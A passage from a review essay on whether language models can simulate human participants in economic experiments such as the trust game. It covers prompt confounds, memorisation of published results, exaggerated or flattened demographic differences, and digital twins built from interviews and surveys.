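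They demonstrated this with 40 supermarket products. They gave GPT-4o mini a price between zero and twice the usual one and asked it to fill in other details. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and for what competing products cost. These prices also tend to rise together in real shops, where an expensive cola is often on sale in an expensive store, but the experiment was meant to change one price and keep everything else the same.

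The simulated purchases were also wrong. Among about 1,000 people who answered the same questions, fewer bought as the price rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even after the researchers excluded the price of zero.

According to Gui and Toubia, the underlying problem is that the prompt can be read as two different questions. The first is what customers do when somebody sets the price at $4, written P(purchase | do(price = $4)). The second is what customers do in situations where the price happens to be $4, written P(purchase | price = $4). These questions have different answers, so a model that receives the same prompt for both must get at least one wrong, however capable it is.

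Trust game prompts leave just as many details unspecified. A prompt that raises the endowment from $10 to $1,000 might also suggest a richer trustor or a different kind of study. Removing the trustee's chance to return money might make the trustee seem needy. That could be one reason GPT-4 gave away $6.3 in the dictator game, although Xie and colleagues' design can't confirm it. A researcher can look for such shifts by asking the model, in separate conversations, to guess the trustee's income, the study's purpose or the players' relationship, and checking whether the guesses change with the treatment.

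Adding the missing details to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of competing products, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its competitors and otherwise refused it, though real shoppers are less attentive. Adding personal characteristics one at a time reduced the errors at first but later increased them, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to anything the prompt mentioned.

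Their preferred remedy is to explain the experiment in the prompt, telling the model that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large.

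But the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customer behavior, so the improvement may come partly from asking for a prediction instead of a decision. In the trust game, a researcher could separate the two effects by testing all four combinations: acting or predicting, with or without a description of the random assignment.

### Results the model may have read

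The trust game was published in 1995, and textbooks, articles and websites describe its results, so a language model's training data almost certainly includes some of them. If the model sends about half its money in the trust game and less in the dictator game, it may be repeating published findings instead of simulating a decision. A model that does this would be useless for a new experiment, which has no published results to repeat.

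*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) therefore uses a less famous game. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The safe choice is 20. A player who expects the other to request 20 should request 19 and receive 39, a player who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. The amount requested thus shows how many steps ahead a player thinks.

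The researchers ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and compared the results with the choices of 108 people. People typically chose 17, three steps below 20. Nearly all the advanced models chose 20 or 19. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its choices varied more than people's. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one. Most models missed the most typical human choice altogether, so the result isn't only due to 1,000 runs making even small differences significant.

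A simulation can also fail by ignoring a rule change that matters to people or by reacting to one that doesn't. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other asks for 11. People chose 19 more often, while the choices of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change at all and those of GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. Another variant, which makes every request below 20 cost the same, had no significant effect on people but shifted the choices of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet considerably.

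To check for memorisation, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the game's instructions. The success rate was close to zero, compared with 75% to 100% for the beauty contest, a famous game that also measures how many steps ahead players think. The researchers therefore suspect that memorisation partly explains why earlier studies found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest.

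This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because some models misunderstood the rules of the less famous game. Claude 3 Opus, for example, sometimes explained its choice as though asking for one shekel more would earn the bonus. Its failure may reflect poor comprehension as well as a lack of published results to copy. The models date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may understand the rules better.

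When given examples of human answers, the models copied them. Giving GPT-4 the original article brought its choices closer to the human ones, but they still differed significantly. GPT-4o matched the human distribution after the researchers trained it on the published choices and reasons, but this shows only that it could learn those results.

Memorisation doesn't guarantee that a model will match human results. The 12 experiments in HumanStudy-Bench date from 1946 to 2003, and many are textbook classics, yet the models missed half of the directional effects. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-4's dictator game average was $2.7 higher than Cox's, so it didn't simply repeat Cox's figures. It may have learned the general finding that people send more when the other player can repay them. Textbooks state the direction of this effect more often than its size, so a model that relied on them would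 probably get the direction right and the size wrong, as GPT-4 did.

The best evidence that recall isn't the full explanation comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of experiments that nobody had published or posted online before its training data ended, so the model must have been generalising from something other than those results. This is encouraging for new survey experiments, but it doesn't show that the same holds for economic games.

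### Testing altered versions

A researcher can test more directly whether a model is recalling published results by altering a familiar experiment so that the published answer no longer fits. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* did this with Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. An alternative version replaced the original scenario with one about sleepiness and driving, according to Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. In the new scenario, an older GPT-3 model obeyed to the end in 75% of cases, compared with 65% of people in Milgram's original. The 10-point gap could come from the model or from the change of scenario.

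Cera Palatsi and colleagues varied the payoffs in a game where two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each player always earns 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, but the payoffs for a lone cooperator and a lone defector vary, which gives 121 games. More than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played them. Few of the 121 games have a well-known answer that a model could repeat.

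Across all the games, people cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 3.1 40% and Qwen 2.5 57%. The two models' averages were about equally far from the human average, so they don't show how the models differed. Llama cooperated more in roughly the same games as people did, while Qwen closely followed the theoretical equilibrium.

Llama's success depended heavily on the procedure. When the researchers only asked it to name its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they had the model reason through guided steps and used a second model to discard illogical answers, a filter they did not apply to the festival visitors' decisions. The researchers also knew the human results while they were improving the procedure, so the close match is partly a result of that work. Their preregistered predictions for games outside the original 121 will be a fairer test once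 people have played those games.

The trust game is easy to alter in the same way:

- **Multiplier.** The researcher could double the money instead of tripling it. In Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, the share that trustees return varies with the multiplier, so a simulated trustee's return ratio should change too.
- **Endowment.** With 13 tokens instead of $10, a model can't reuse the familiar answers of $5 and $10, and half is no longer a whole number.
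- **Cover story.** The prompt could describe a farmer who lends seed to a neighbour and leave out words such as "trust", "investment" and "player", while keeping the payoffs the same.

Each altered version needs new human participants, because the change may affect people too. Suppose people send $5.20 in the standard game and $3.90 in an altered one, while a model sends $5.50 in the standard game and $5.40 in the altered one. The model's error is only $0.30 in the standard game but $1.50 in the altered one. The change reduced the amount sent by $1.30 for people but only $0.10 for the model. This result would suggest that the model had learned the standard result but couldn't predict the new one.

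The human results must also stay unpublished until the simulation is finished. Ideally, researchers should preregister the prompts before anyone sees the human data, since a researcher who can adjust the prompt afterwards will usually find one that fits. The human sample should be large enough to estimate the change between versions, not just the average in each. If individual amounts have a standard deviation of $2.94, as in the original experiment, then with 100 people in each version the difference would have a margin of error of about $0.80. That is enough to detect the invented drop of $1.30, but not to tell whether a model's effect is off by 50 cents.

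## Demographic differences

"Demographic differences in trust" can refer to differences between senders, such as whether men send more than women, or between partners, such as whether people send more to women than to men. Suppose male personas send $6.00 to men and $6.40 to women, while female personas send $5.40 to men and $5.80 to women. Men then send $0.60 more than women, and women receive $0.40 more than men. Neither difference determines the other, so a simulation can get one right and the other wrong. A researcher who wants to measure both has to run all four combinations of sender and partner gender.

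### Human differences by sex and country

*Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness* provides the best human evidence on whether men and women play the trust game differently. This meta-analysis pools 174 effect sizes for the trust game from 77 papers, with 17,082 participants in 23 countries. It measures each difference with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. Men sent more than women (*g* = 0.22). The researchers expected women to return more, but found no significant sex difference in trustworthiness (*g* = 0.09).

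A *g* of 0.22 is a gap of about $0.65 between men and women, using the original experiment's standard deviation of $2.94. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would send more than a randomly chosen woman only about 56% of the time, and sex would explain about 1% of the variance. A simulation in which men and women send very different amounts is therefore wrong, even if the men send more.

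A human study would need about 325 men and 325 women for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.22 standard deviations. Xie and colleagues used 53 personas, and Mannekote and colleagues used 50. With 25 male and 25 female personas, the margin of error is about ±0.55 standard deviations. An observed difference of 0.22 would therefore be compatible with no true difference or with one more than three times as large.

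The same meta-analysis covers the gift-exchange game, a variant in which one player typically offers a wage and the other chooses how hard to work. In this game, by contrast, the sex difference in trust was not significant (*g* = 0.15), but men were more trustworthy than women (*g* = 0.33). The researchers suggest that men cooperate more than women when the experimenter multiplies the money they transfer, and that the sexes don't differ otherwise, but they say this needs more evidence. If it holds up, it would make a good test for a simulation, because a model that merely reproduces the idea that men are more trusting would probably show the same gap with and without the multiplier.

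Johnson and Mislin found that people in Africa send less than people in North America. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences* gives a broader picture of differences between countries. It presents the Global Preference Survey, which asked roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries about risk taking, patience, altruism, trust, and their willingness to reward kindness and punish unfairness. The answers differed substantially between countries, but even more between people in the same country. They also varied with age, sex and cognitive ability. A persona that specifies only a nationality should therefore leave most of a person's behaviour undetermined.

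This survey measures trust by asking people to rate one statement, "I assume that people have only the best intentions", from 0 to 10, so it doesn't give a benchmark in dollars. Someone may agree with the statement and still keep most of the $10, which makes the survey more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how much they will send.

### How models treat different partners

Players in the standard trust game are anonymous, so the pooled difference between male and female players doesn't measure how people respond to a partner's sex. Xie and colleagues tested this with language models by stating the trustee's sex in the prompt. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.9 when the trustee's sex was unspecified. It sent $0.55 more than that to women and $0.21 less to men, a gap of $0.76. Most of the other models also sent more to women.

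Xie and colleagues call this a gender bias, but they give no human figures for the same comparison, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 is faithfully reproducing a human preference for women or adding one that real trustors don't have. The size of the $0.76 gap is also uncertain. If GPT-4's answers varied as much here as in the comparison with the dictator game, the 95% confidence interval runs from nearly zero to about $1.50. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that men send more than women, because that finding is about the sender's gender rather than the recipient's.

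Yan and colleagues varied the partner more widely. They first estimated what share of the money GPT-4.1 expects trustees to return to an unspecified trustor, then repeated the procedure with trustors described as, for example, a doctor, an AI or a named public figure. The average expected share ranged from 0.298 to 0.447.

To explain these differences, they used two dimensions from research on stereotypes. Warmth means good intentions towards others, and competence means ability. They described four trustors who were high or low on each and fitted the formula

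expected return ratio = 0.184 + 0.161*W* + 0.017*C* + 0.086*WC*

where *W* and *C* are 1 for high and 0 for low. This gives:

| Trustor | Expected return ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither warm nor competent | 0.184 |
| Competent only | 0.201 |
| Warm only | 0.345 |
| Warm and competent | 0.448 |

Trustors break even when trustees return one third of what they receive, so on these figures only warm trustors gain from trusting. Competence makes little difference unless the trustor is also warm.

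Yan and colleagues next asked GPT-4.1 to rate the warmth and competence of the doctor, the public figures and the other trustors, and put the ratings into the formula. It rated Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, which gives a predicted return ratio of about 0.30. Mahatma Gandhi's ratings of 0.95 and 0.90 give about 0.43. Across all personas, the formula explained 81% of the variation in expected returns.

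The ratings and the expected returns come from the same model, so the 81% shows that GPT-4.1 applies its stereotypes consistently, not that people would return money in the same way. The direction is plausible, because psychologists have often found that people give more weight to warmth than to competence when they judge others, but the sizes are untested. Yan and colleagues treat GPT-4.1 as a substitute for human trustees because its distribution of expected returns for an unspecified trustor was the closest to the human distribution. That match is no evidence about how people respond to a doctor or a billionaire. The descriptions also leave the model little to infer, since the trustor who is both warm and competent, for instance, is known for "profound benevolence".

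Such preferences may come from descriptions of a group in a model's training texts. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. The texts for one copy described these users as mostly wanting to help others, while the texts for another covered the same tasks and settings but described the users as mostly wanting to exploit others. In a trust game adapted from Xie and colleagues, both copies were then given a record in which the partner had been generous in ten earlier exchanges. The copy trained on texts about exploitative users sent $7.3 if the prompt called the partner a person, but $3.7 if it called the partner an AI user. The other copy sent about $8.6 in both cases.

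The partner's record was identical in all these cases, so only the label and the training texts can account for the gap. But the training did more than create distrust of one group, because without any record, both copies sent more than the original model, even the one that had read about exploitation. The researchers also chose the texts deliberately, and AI users are a different kind of group from women or Germans. The experiment shows one way a preference for certain partners can arise, but it can't establish that GPT-4's preference for women arose that way.

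### Predicted and simulated group differences

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* returns to the decider, comparing models' predictions about groups with the choices of their own personas. Mannekote and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to compare the predicted and simulated order of the groups. With *n* groups and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × the sum of the squared differences in rank ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

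Their second measure is eta squared, or η², the share of the variation in amounts sent that lies between groups:

η² = variation between group averages ÷ total variation

Mannekote and colleagues calculated the difference between the predicted and simulated values of η². They asked for the predictions in three ways. The model ranked groups by "interpersonal trust" without any mention of the game, ranked them after reading the game's rules, or estimated the average and standard deviation of the dollars each group would send. The table gives the median correlation, then the median difference in η², across nine characteristics.

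| Question to the model | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1, larger | Llama 3.1, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the rules | 0.80 / 0.02 | 0.49 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.09 |
| Trust, with the rules | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.40 / 0.09 |
| Dollars sent | 0.83 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

Explaining the game halved the correlation for two models and left it about the same for the third. Asking for dollar amounts produced the largest errors in η² for all three models.

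The correlations differed widely between characteristics, which the medians do not show. For openness, the predicted and simulated orders agreed perfectly in all nine combinations of model and question. For education, the correlation was negative in all nine. For age, the correlations were −0.20, −1.00 and 0.00 when the models ranked age groups by trust without the rules, but 0.80, 1.00 and 0.40 when they estimated dollars. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since even a random order reaches a correlation of 0.5 or more half of the time if a characteristic has only three groups. Sex is not among the nine characteristics.

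Mannekote and colleagues report that the models' dollar estimates systematically overstate the effects of single traits. For the larger Llama model, the predicted η² exceeded the simulated η² by 0.54 for openness and 0.49 for conscientiousness. If both differences are overestimates, the model attributed at least 54% of all variation to openness and at least 49% to conscientiousness. These shares add up to at least 103%, but the total can't exceed 100% because the researchers drew the traits independently, so the two predictions are inconsistent with each other.

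A researcher who knows how human groups differ might write that difference into the prompt. Mannekote and colleagues tested this by giving the models an order of groups to follow. Some received their own predicted order, and others received an altered version that correlated 0.80 or 0.20 with it. The table shows how well the simulated choices followed the order in the prompt. The prompt for the first row contained no order, so that row compares the choices with the model's own prediction.

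| Order in the prompt | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1, larger | Llama 3.1, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered (0.80) | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Strongly altered (0.20) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both Llama models followed their own predictions more closely when given them, but Gemma 2 stopped following its predictions. None of the models reliably followed an altered order. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that imposed beliefs undermine consistency, but the figures don't quite establish this. A model that ignored the imposed order would also score lower as that order moved further from its own prediction, with very roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for the slight alteration and 0.1 for the strong one. The tested models scored at or above that level after the strong alteration. Whether or not the conclusion is right, telling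 a model that men send slightly more than women does not guarantee that its male personas will do so, let alone by the right amount.

In the final test, a model predicted how much a single persona would send in each of up to six rounds to a trustee who always returned $1, $3 or $5, or everything available if that was less. The model then played the rounds as that persona. The average error, in dollars, mostly grew as the model predicted further ahead, but for the smaller Llama model it stayed level or fell slightly against the trustees who returned $3 or $5.

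### A simulated survey of 74 countries

Mannekote and colleagues compared models only with themselves, but *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* compares them with people, and on a much larger scale. The researchers gave models the age, sex, region, country and self-rated cognitive ability of about 70,000 real participants in the Global Preference Survey, then asked the models the survey's questions. They tested seven models, mostly in the participants' own languages, and ran one of them, GPT-4o mini, a second time in English.

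The models did moderately well on some preferences and badly on trust. Within each country, the researchers correlated each set of simulated answers with the real participants' answers. Across all these comparisons, the correlation was positive in 99% of cases for risk taking and 51% for trust, which is about what random answers would achieve. GPT-4o's correlation for trust was positive in only 22% of countries. In most of the others, the people it predicted would be more trusting were, if anything, less trusting.

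The language of the prompt may matter. GPT-4o mini's correlation for trust was positive in 84% of countries with prompts in local languages and in 36% with prompts in English. The comparison is imperfect because the program for the first run mistakenly rejected every answer of 0 on the rating questions, including the one on trust, and asked again until the model gave another number. Still, the gap is large enough to justify testing prompts in both English and local languages.

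The simulations reproduced differences between groups better. The researchers counted a match when the human and simulated differences were both significant and had the same direction, or when neither was significant. For sex, age and cognitive ability, 77% of the comparisons matched. Seven of the eight sets of simulated answers matched on the sex difference in trust. These matches are weak evidence that the differences were similar in size, since a simulated difference five times too large would still count. The sizes of the simulated and human sex differences correlated strongly (0.88), but that correlation uses only six human values, one for each preference, each compared with all eight sets of simulated answers.

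In the survey simulation, the models' country averages matched human averages only to a limited extent. When the researchers divided countries by cultural measures, such as how much they value tradition, only 50% of the comparisons matched. Larger samples wouldn't solve this problem, because the averages are already precise. When the researchers split each country's participants into two random halves, the country averages from the two halves correlated at about 0.98 for people and 0.99 for models.

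The fit was better in countries with higher incomes and better digital infrastructure, and it had no clear relation to population or the number of internet users. *Beyond WEIRD can synthetic survey participants substitute for humans in global policy research?* similarly found that GPT-4's simulated participants tended to track human answers less closely in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. Translating the prompt may not fix this. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgements changed with the language of the prompt, but that these changes did not reproduce the differences between countries.

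None of these studies used the trust game. They give reason to doubt simulated differences between countries in how much players send and return, but measuring the errors requires a trust game played under the same rules in several countries.

### Exaggerated and flattened groups

As with treatment effects, a simulated gap that is right in dollars can be too large in standard deviations if simulated answers vary too little. Suppose men send $0.60 more than women among both people and simulated participants. If the standard deviation within each sex is $3.50 for people and $0.40 for simulated participants, the gap is 0.17 standard deviations for people and 1.5 for simulated participants.

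For two groups of equal size, the share of variance that the group explains is

η² = (gap ÷ 2)² ÷ ((gap ÷ 2)² + variance within groups)

For the people, this is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 12.25), or 0.7%. For the simulated participants, it is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.16), or 36%. The next table adds two cases in which the gap itself is five times too large. The last column is calculated assuming bell-shaped distributions.

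| Gap | Spread within groups | Standardised gap | Variance explained by sex | A random man sends more than a random woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $3.50 | 0.17 | 0.7% | 55% |
| $0.60 | $0.40 | 1.5 | 36% | 86% |
| $3.00 | $3.50 | 0.86 | 16% | 73% |
| $3.00 | $0.40 | 7.5 | 93% | nearly always |

The model makes the members of each group too similar in the second row and the gap between the groups too large in the third. Both errors make sex look more important than it is, and a researcher who reports only the standardised gap or η² can't distinguish them. They also need different corrections. Shrinking the gap wouldn't fix the second row, because reducing its standardised size to the correct 0.17 would leave a gap of only $0.07.

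Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested written answers for both kinds of distortion. They asked nine open questions of 3,200 people in the United States and of four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They prompted the models to speak from the perspective of one of 16 identities, defined by race, sex, age or disability. Some human participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Each group and each model gave 100 answers per question.

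The researchers then checked whether the models' answers were closer to what members of a group wrote about themselves or to what outsiders wrote in their place. They call it misportrayal when the outsiders' version is closer. For a question about what it is like to have a given identity in America, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures and four models. The answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, responding as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

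The results for women depended on the question. On political issues, the models' answers as women were closer to the outsiders' version in 26 of 48 comparisons. The researchers found no such pattern in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, because the identity made little difference to the answers. Choosing an amount in the trust game may be more like these constrained tasks than like writing an essay about one's life, so it could involve less misportrayal. But Xie and colleagues had their personas write out beliefs and desires first, which gives stereotypes more opportunity to influence the amount.

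Flattening was more general, with all four models giving less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute both problems to training and expect newer models to share them. They explain misportrayal by pointing out that people rarely state their own identity when writing online, so much of the text that names a group comes from outsiders. This explanation is plausible and is consistent with the trust game results of Kumar and colleagues, in which descriptions of a group changed how a model treated that group's members.

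Their explanation of flattening, that training rewards the most likely text and so discourages variety, is less convincing. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If 60% of a group would send $5 and 40% would send $10, the best possible model would give those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, rather than always answering $5. Flattening therefore needs a further cause, such as instruction tuning, so it is less certain that every future model will have the problem.

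Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found that personas' attitudes predicted one another much more strongly than real people's did. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, on 52 questions about attitudes. Researchers who simulate several games with the same personas could have a similar problem, because a persona that is cautious or generous in one game may be so in all of them.

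### Other ways to signal identity

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also tested several remedies, including replacing the label with a name that Americans associate with the group, such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man". People often sign what they write, so names may be more closely associated than labels with text written by members of the group. Names generally moved the models' answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups wrote, with some exceptions, such as Black men in Llama 2. They helped less for White men and White women.

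In the trust game, a name can indicate the sex or race of the decider or partner without drawing attention to it. But a first name can also suggest an age, a class or a region, so a difference in results between Darnell and another name isn't necessarily due to race. Using many names for each group and checking whether the result depends on a few of them would reduce this problem. Names also reveal little about other relevant traits, such as disability and education.

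Raising the temperature did not eliminate flattening. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on all measures except the number of unusual words and phrases. In the trust game, a higher temperature would reduce the 36% in the example, but only by adding random variation within each sex.

Demographic labels aren't necessary to get a wide range of answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried personality types, political views, astrological signs and short random descriptions that mention things like pets and favourite meals. The random descriptions produced the widest range in three of the four models they tested. This approach suits a pilot study meant to find unexpected reactions to the instructions. It doesn't help estimate a sex difference, and the researchers did not compare these answers with human ones.

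Giving a model more detailed material about a culture or a person may make it rely less on stereotypes. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja build "synthetic cultural agents" in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations* to represent populations outside rich Western countries in classic experiments. Other researchers build agents from interviews with real people.

Whatever else the persona contains, it helps to run the game once without mentioning sex. If men and women differ by $0.65 in the human data but by $3.00 in the simulation, the version without the label will often be closer to both groups than the versions that specify sex.

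## Simulating particular people and training on human choices

An invented persona doesn't correspond to a real person, so a researcher can't check whether it sends the right amount. Researchers can tie simulated participants more closely to real people in two main ways. They can give the model detailed information about a real person and have it predict that person's choices, or they can train the model on large numbers of human decisions.

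The life stories that Liu and colleagues gave their personas were invented too. Adding these stories made eight of the ten models match the human results of the four strategic experiments, including the trust game, less closely.

### Why a good average can hide poor individual predictions

The usual measure of individual prediction is the correlation, across people, between what each person sent and what their simulated counterpart sent. It shows whether the simulation can tell trusting people from cautious ones, and it ignores the average completely. Here are five invented people and three simulations of them:

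| | Real amount | Everyone sends $5 | Right amounts, wrong people | Right order, wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | $0 | $5 | $3 | $6.00 |
| Person B | $3 | $5 | $10 | $7.20 |
| Person C | $5 | $5 | $5 | $8.00 |
| Person D | $7 | $5 | $0 | $8.80 |
| Person E | $10 | $5 | $7 | $10.00 |
| Average | $5 | $5 | $5 | $8 |
| Standard deviation | $3.41 | $0 | $3.41 | $1.36 |
| Average error per person | | $2.80 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
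| Correlation with real amounts | | undefined | 0 | 1 |

The simulation that assigns the right amounts to the wrong people matches the human average and distribution exactly, but it gives no information about who sends what. The simulation that puts people in the right order has a correlation of 1, but its average is $3 too high, and its error per person is larger than the error from predicting $5 for everyone.

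A formula connects these quantities. If σₕ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated amounts and *r* is their correlation, then

average squared error = (difference between the averages)² + σₕ² + σₘ² − 2*r*σₕσₘ

For a given correlation, the error is smallest when σₘ = *r*σₕ. With a correlation of 0.2, the best individual predictions would vary only a fifth as much as people do. Their squared error would be 0.96σₕ², slightly below the σₕ² from predicting the human average for everyone. A simulation with the same correlation and the full human spread would have an error of 1.6σₕ². When correlations are weak, a researcher has to choose between minimizing error for individuals and reproducing the spread of human choices.

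### Interviews with 1,052 people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, and played five games for real money: the dictator game, both roles of the trust game, a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the trustor had $3, and the experimenters tripled the amount the trustor sent.

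The researchers gave the model a person's interview, their other survey answers or both, and asked how that person had responded. They used GPT-4o in the first analysis and Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and responses to the questions whose answers it had to predict.

People don't always answer the same way twice, so the participants repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. Park and colleagues define normalised accuracy as the simulation's accuracy divided by participants' agreement with their own earlier answers. The table gives this ratio for the averages, and the average error in the five games on a scale from 0 to 1.

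| Prediction | Survey accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% | 44% | 0.39 |
| Same answer for everyone (most common in the survey, average in the games) | 59.3% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 0.29 |
| Model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 0.24 |
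| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.21 |

Normalised accuracy makes weak predictions look good, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that score and people's own consistency a simulation closes. Simulations given both interviews and surveys close about two thirds of it, and those given demographic details close about 5%. Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%, because a prediction of what someone usually says can match a single answer more often than that person's next answer does.

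The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the games, where the prompted simulations were about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone. An error of 0.29 is large, since being wrong by $1 about a trustor's choice is an error of 0.33. These figures pool all five games, so they don't show whether the model predicted trustors better than trustees.

The trained model gave nearly everyone the same answer, so its lower error of 0.24 is not evidence that it had learned to tell people apart. Giving everyone the same answer can produce a lower absolute error than predicting the mean, because the median minimizes absolute error. If 70% of people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, predicting 0.7 for each person gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting that everyone cooperates gives 0.30.

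For the games, Park and colleagues also report correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 for simulations based on interviews or surveys and about 0.56 for those based on demographic details or a short self-description. They calculated these across the five games for each person and then averaged over people, so the figures don't measure the correlation across people in the trust game. If most people give more in one game than in another, a simulation that gives everyone the same five answers will still correlate with most of them. This may be why the correlations seem high for simulations that did no better than the average choice.

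For the survey, richer information improved the averages and the spread of answers as well as individual predictions. The typical error in a question's average fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the simulated spread rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. In five separate experiments, the simulations still exaggerated treatment effects, but by a median factor of 4.9 instead of 8.2. In the games, the simulated choices stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that people express their values in interviews but don't show how they act on them when money is at stake.

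### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person based on detailed data about them. Toubia and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a data set for building such twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions in four waves, which took about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known behavioural experiments.

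Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their twins. This is a harder test than predicting one survey answer from others in the same survey. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The main results, with GPT-4.1, were:

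| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the possible range. Hundreds of answers about a person made predictions almost no more accurate than 14 demographic details did. They raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 explains only about 4% of the variation between people. The correlation is above zero even without information about the person because some participants saw different versions of a question.

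Correlation can improve much more than accuracy. When the twins predicted people's ratings of how little control they felt they had, the full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at ranking people, but the ratings they predicted were almost as far from the real ones as before.

The twins' average answer also differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of simulations based only on demographics than to those of the people they represented, so the extra data had not removed the reliance on group membership. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income. Changing the model or the temperature raised the correlation to 0.232 at best.

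Two findings are especially relevant to the trust game. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, which could lead simulated trustors to send too much. They also showed a strong default effect (the tendency to keep a preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that twins, too, may recall published results.

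Peng and colleagues questioned the earlier results of Park and colleagues partly because the interviews might have contained answers to the test questions. In the current version of their paper, Park and colleagues compared 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey items that overlapped. They also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests. Their simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they had captured something specific to the person.

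These results are compatible, because rich data help when they are closely related to what the researcher wants to predict, as when one political attitude is used to predict another. Neither project gives good evidence that such data help predict how much someone will send in a trust game. Other researchers also can't rerun the interview simulations, because Park and colleagues have not released the transcripts. Three members of the team have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour.

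### Models trained on human decisions

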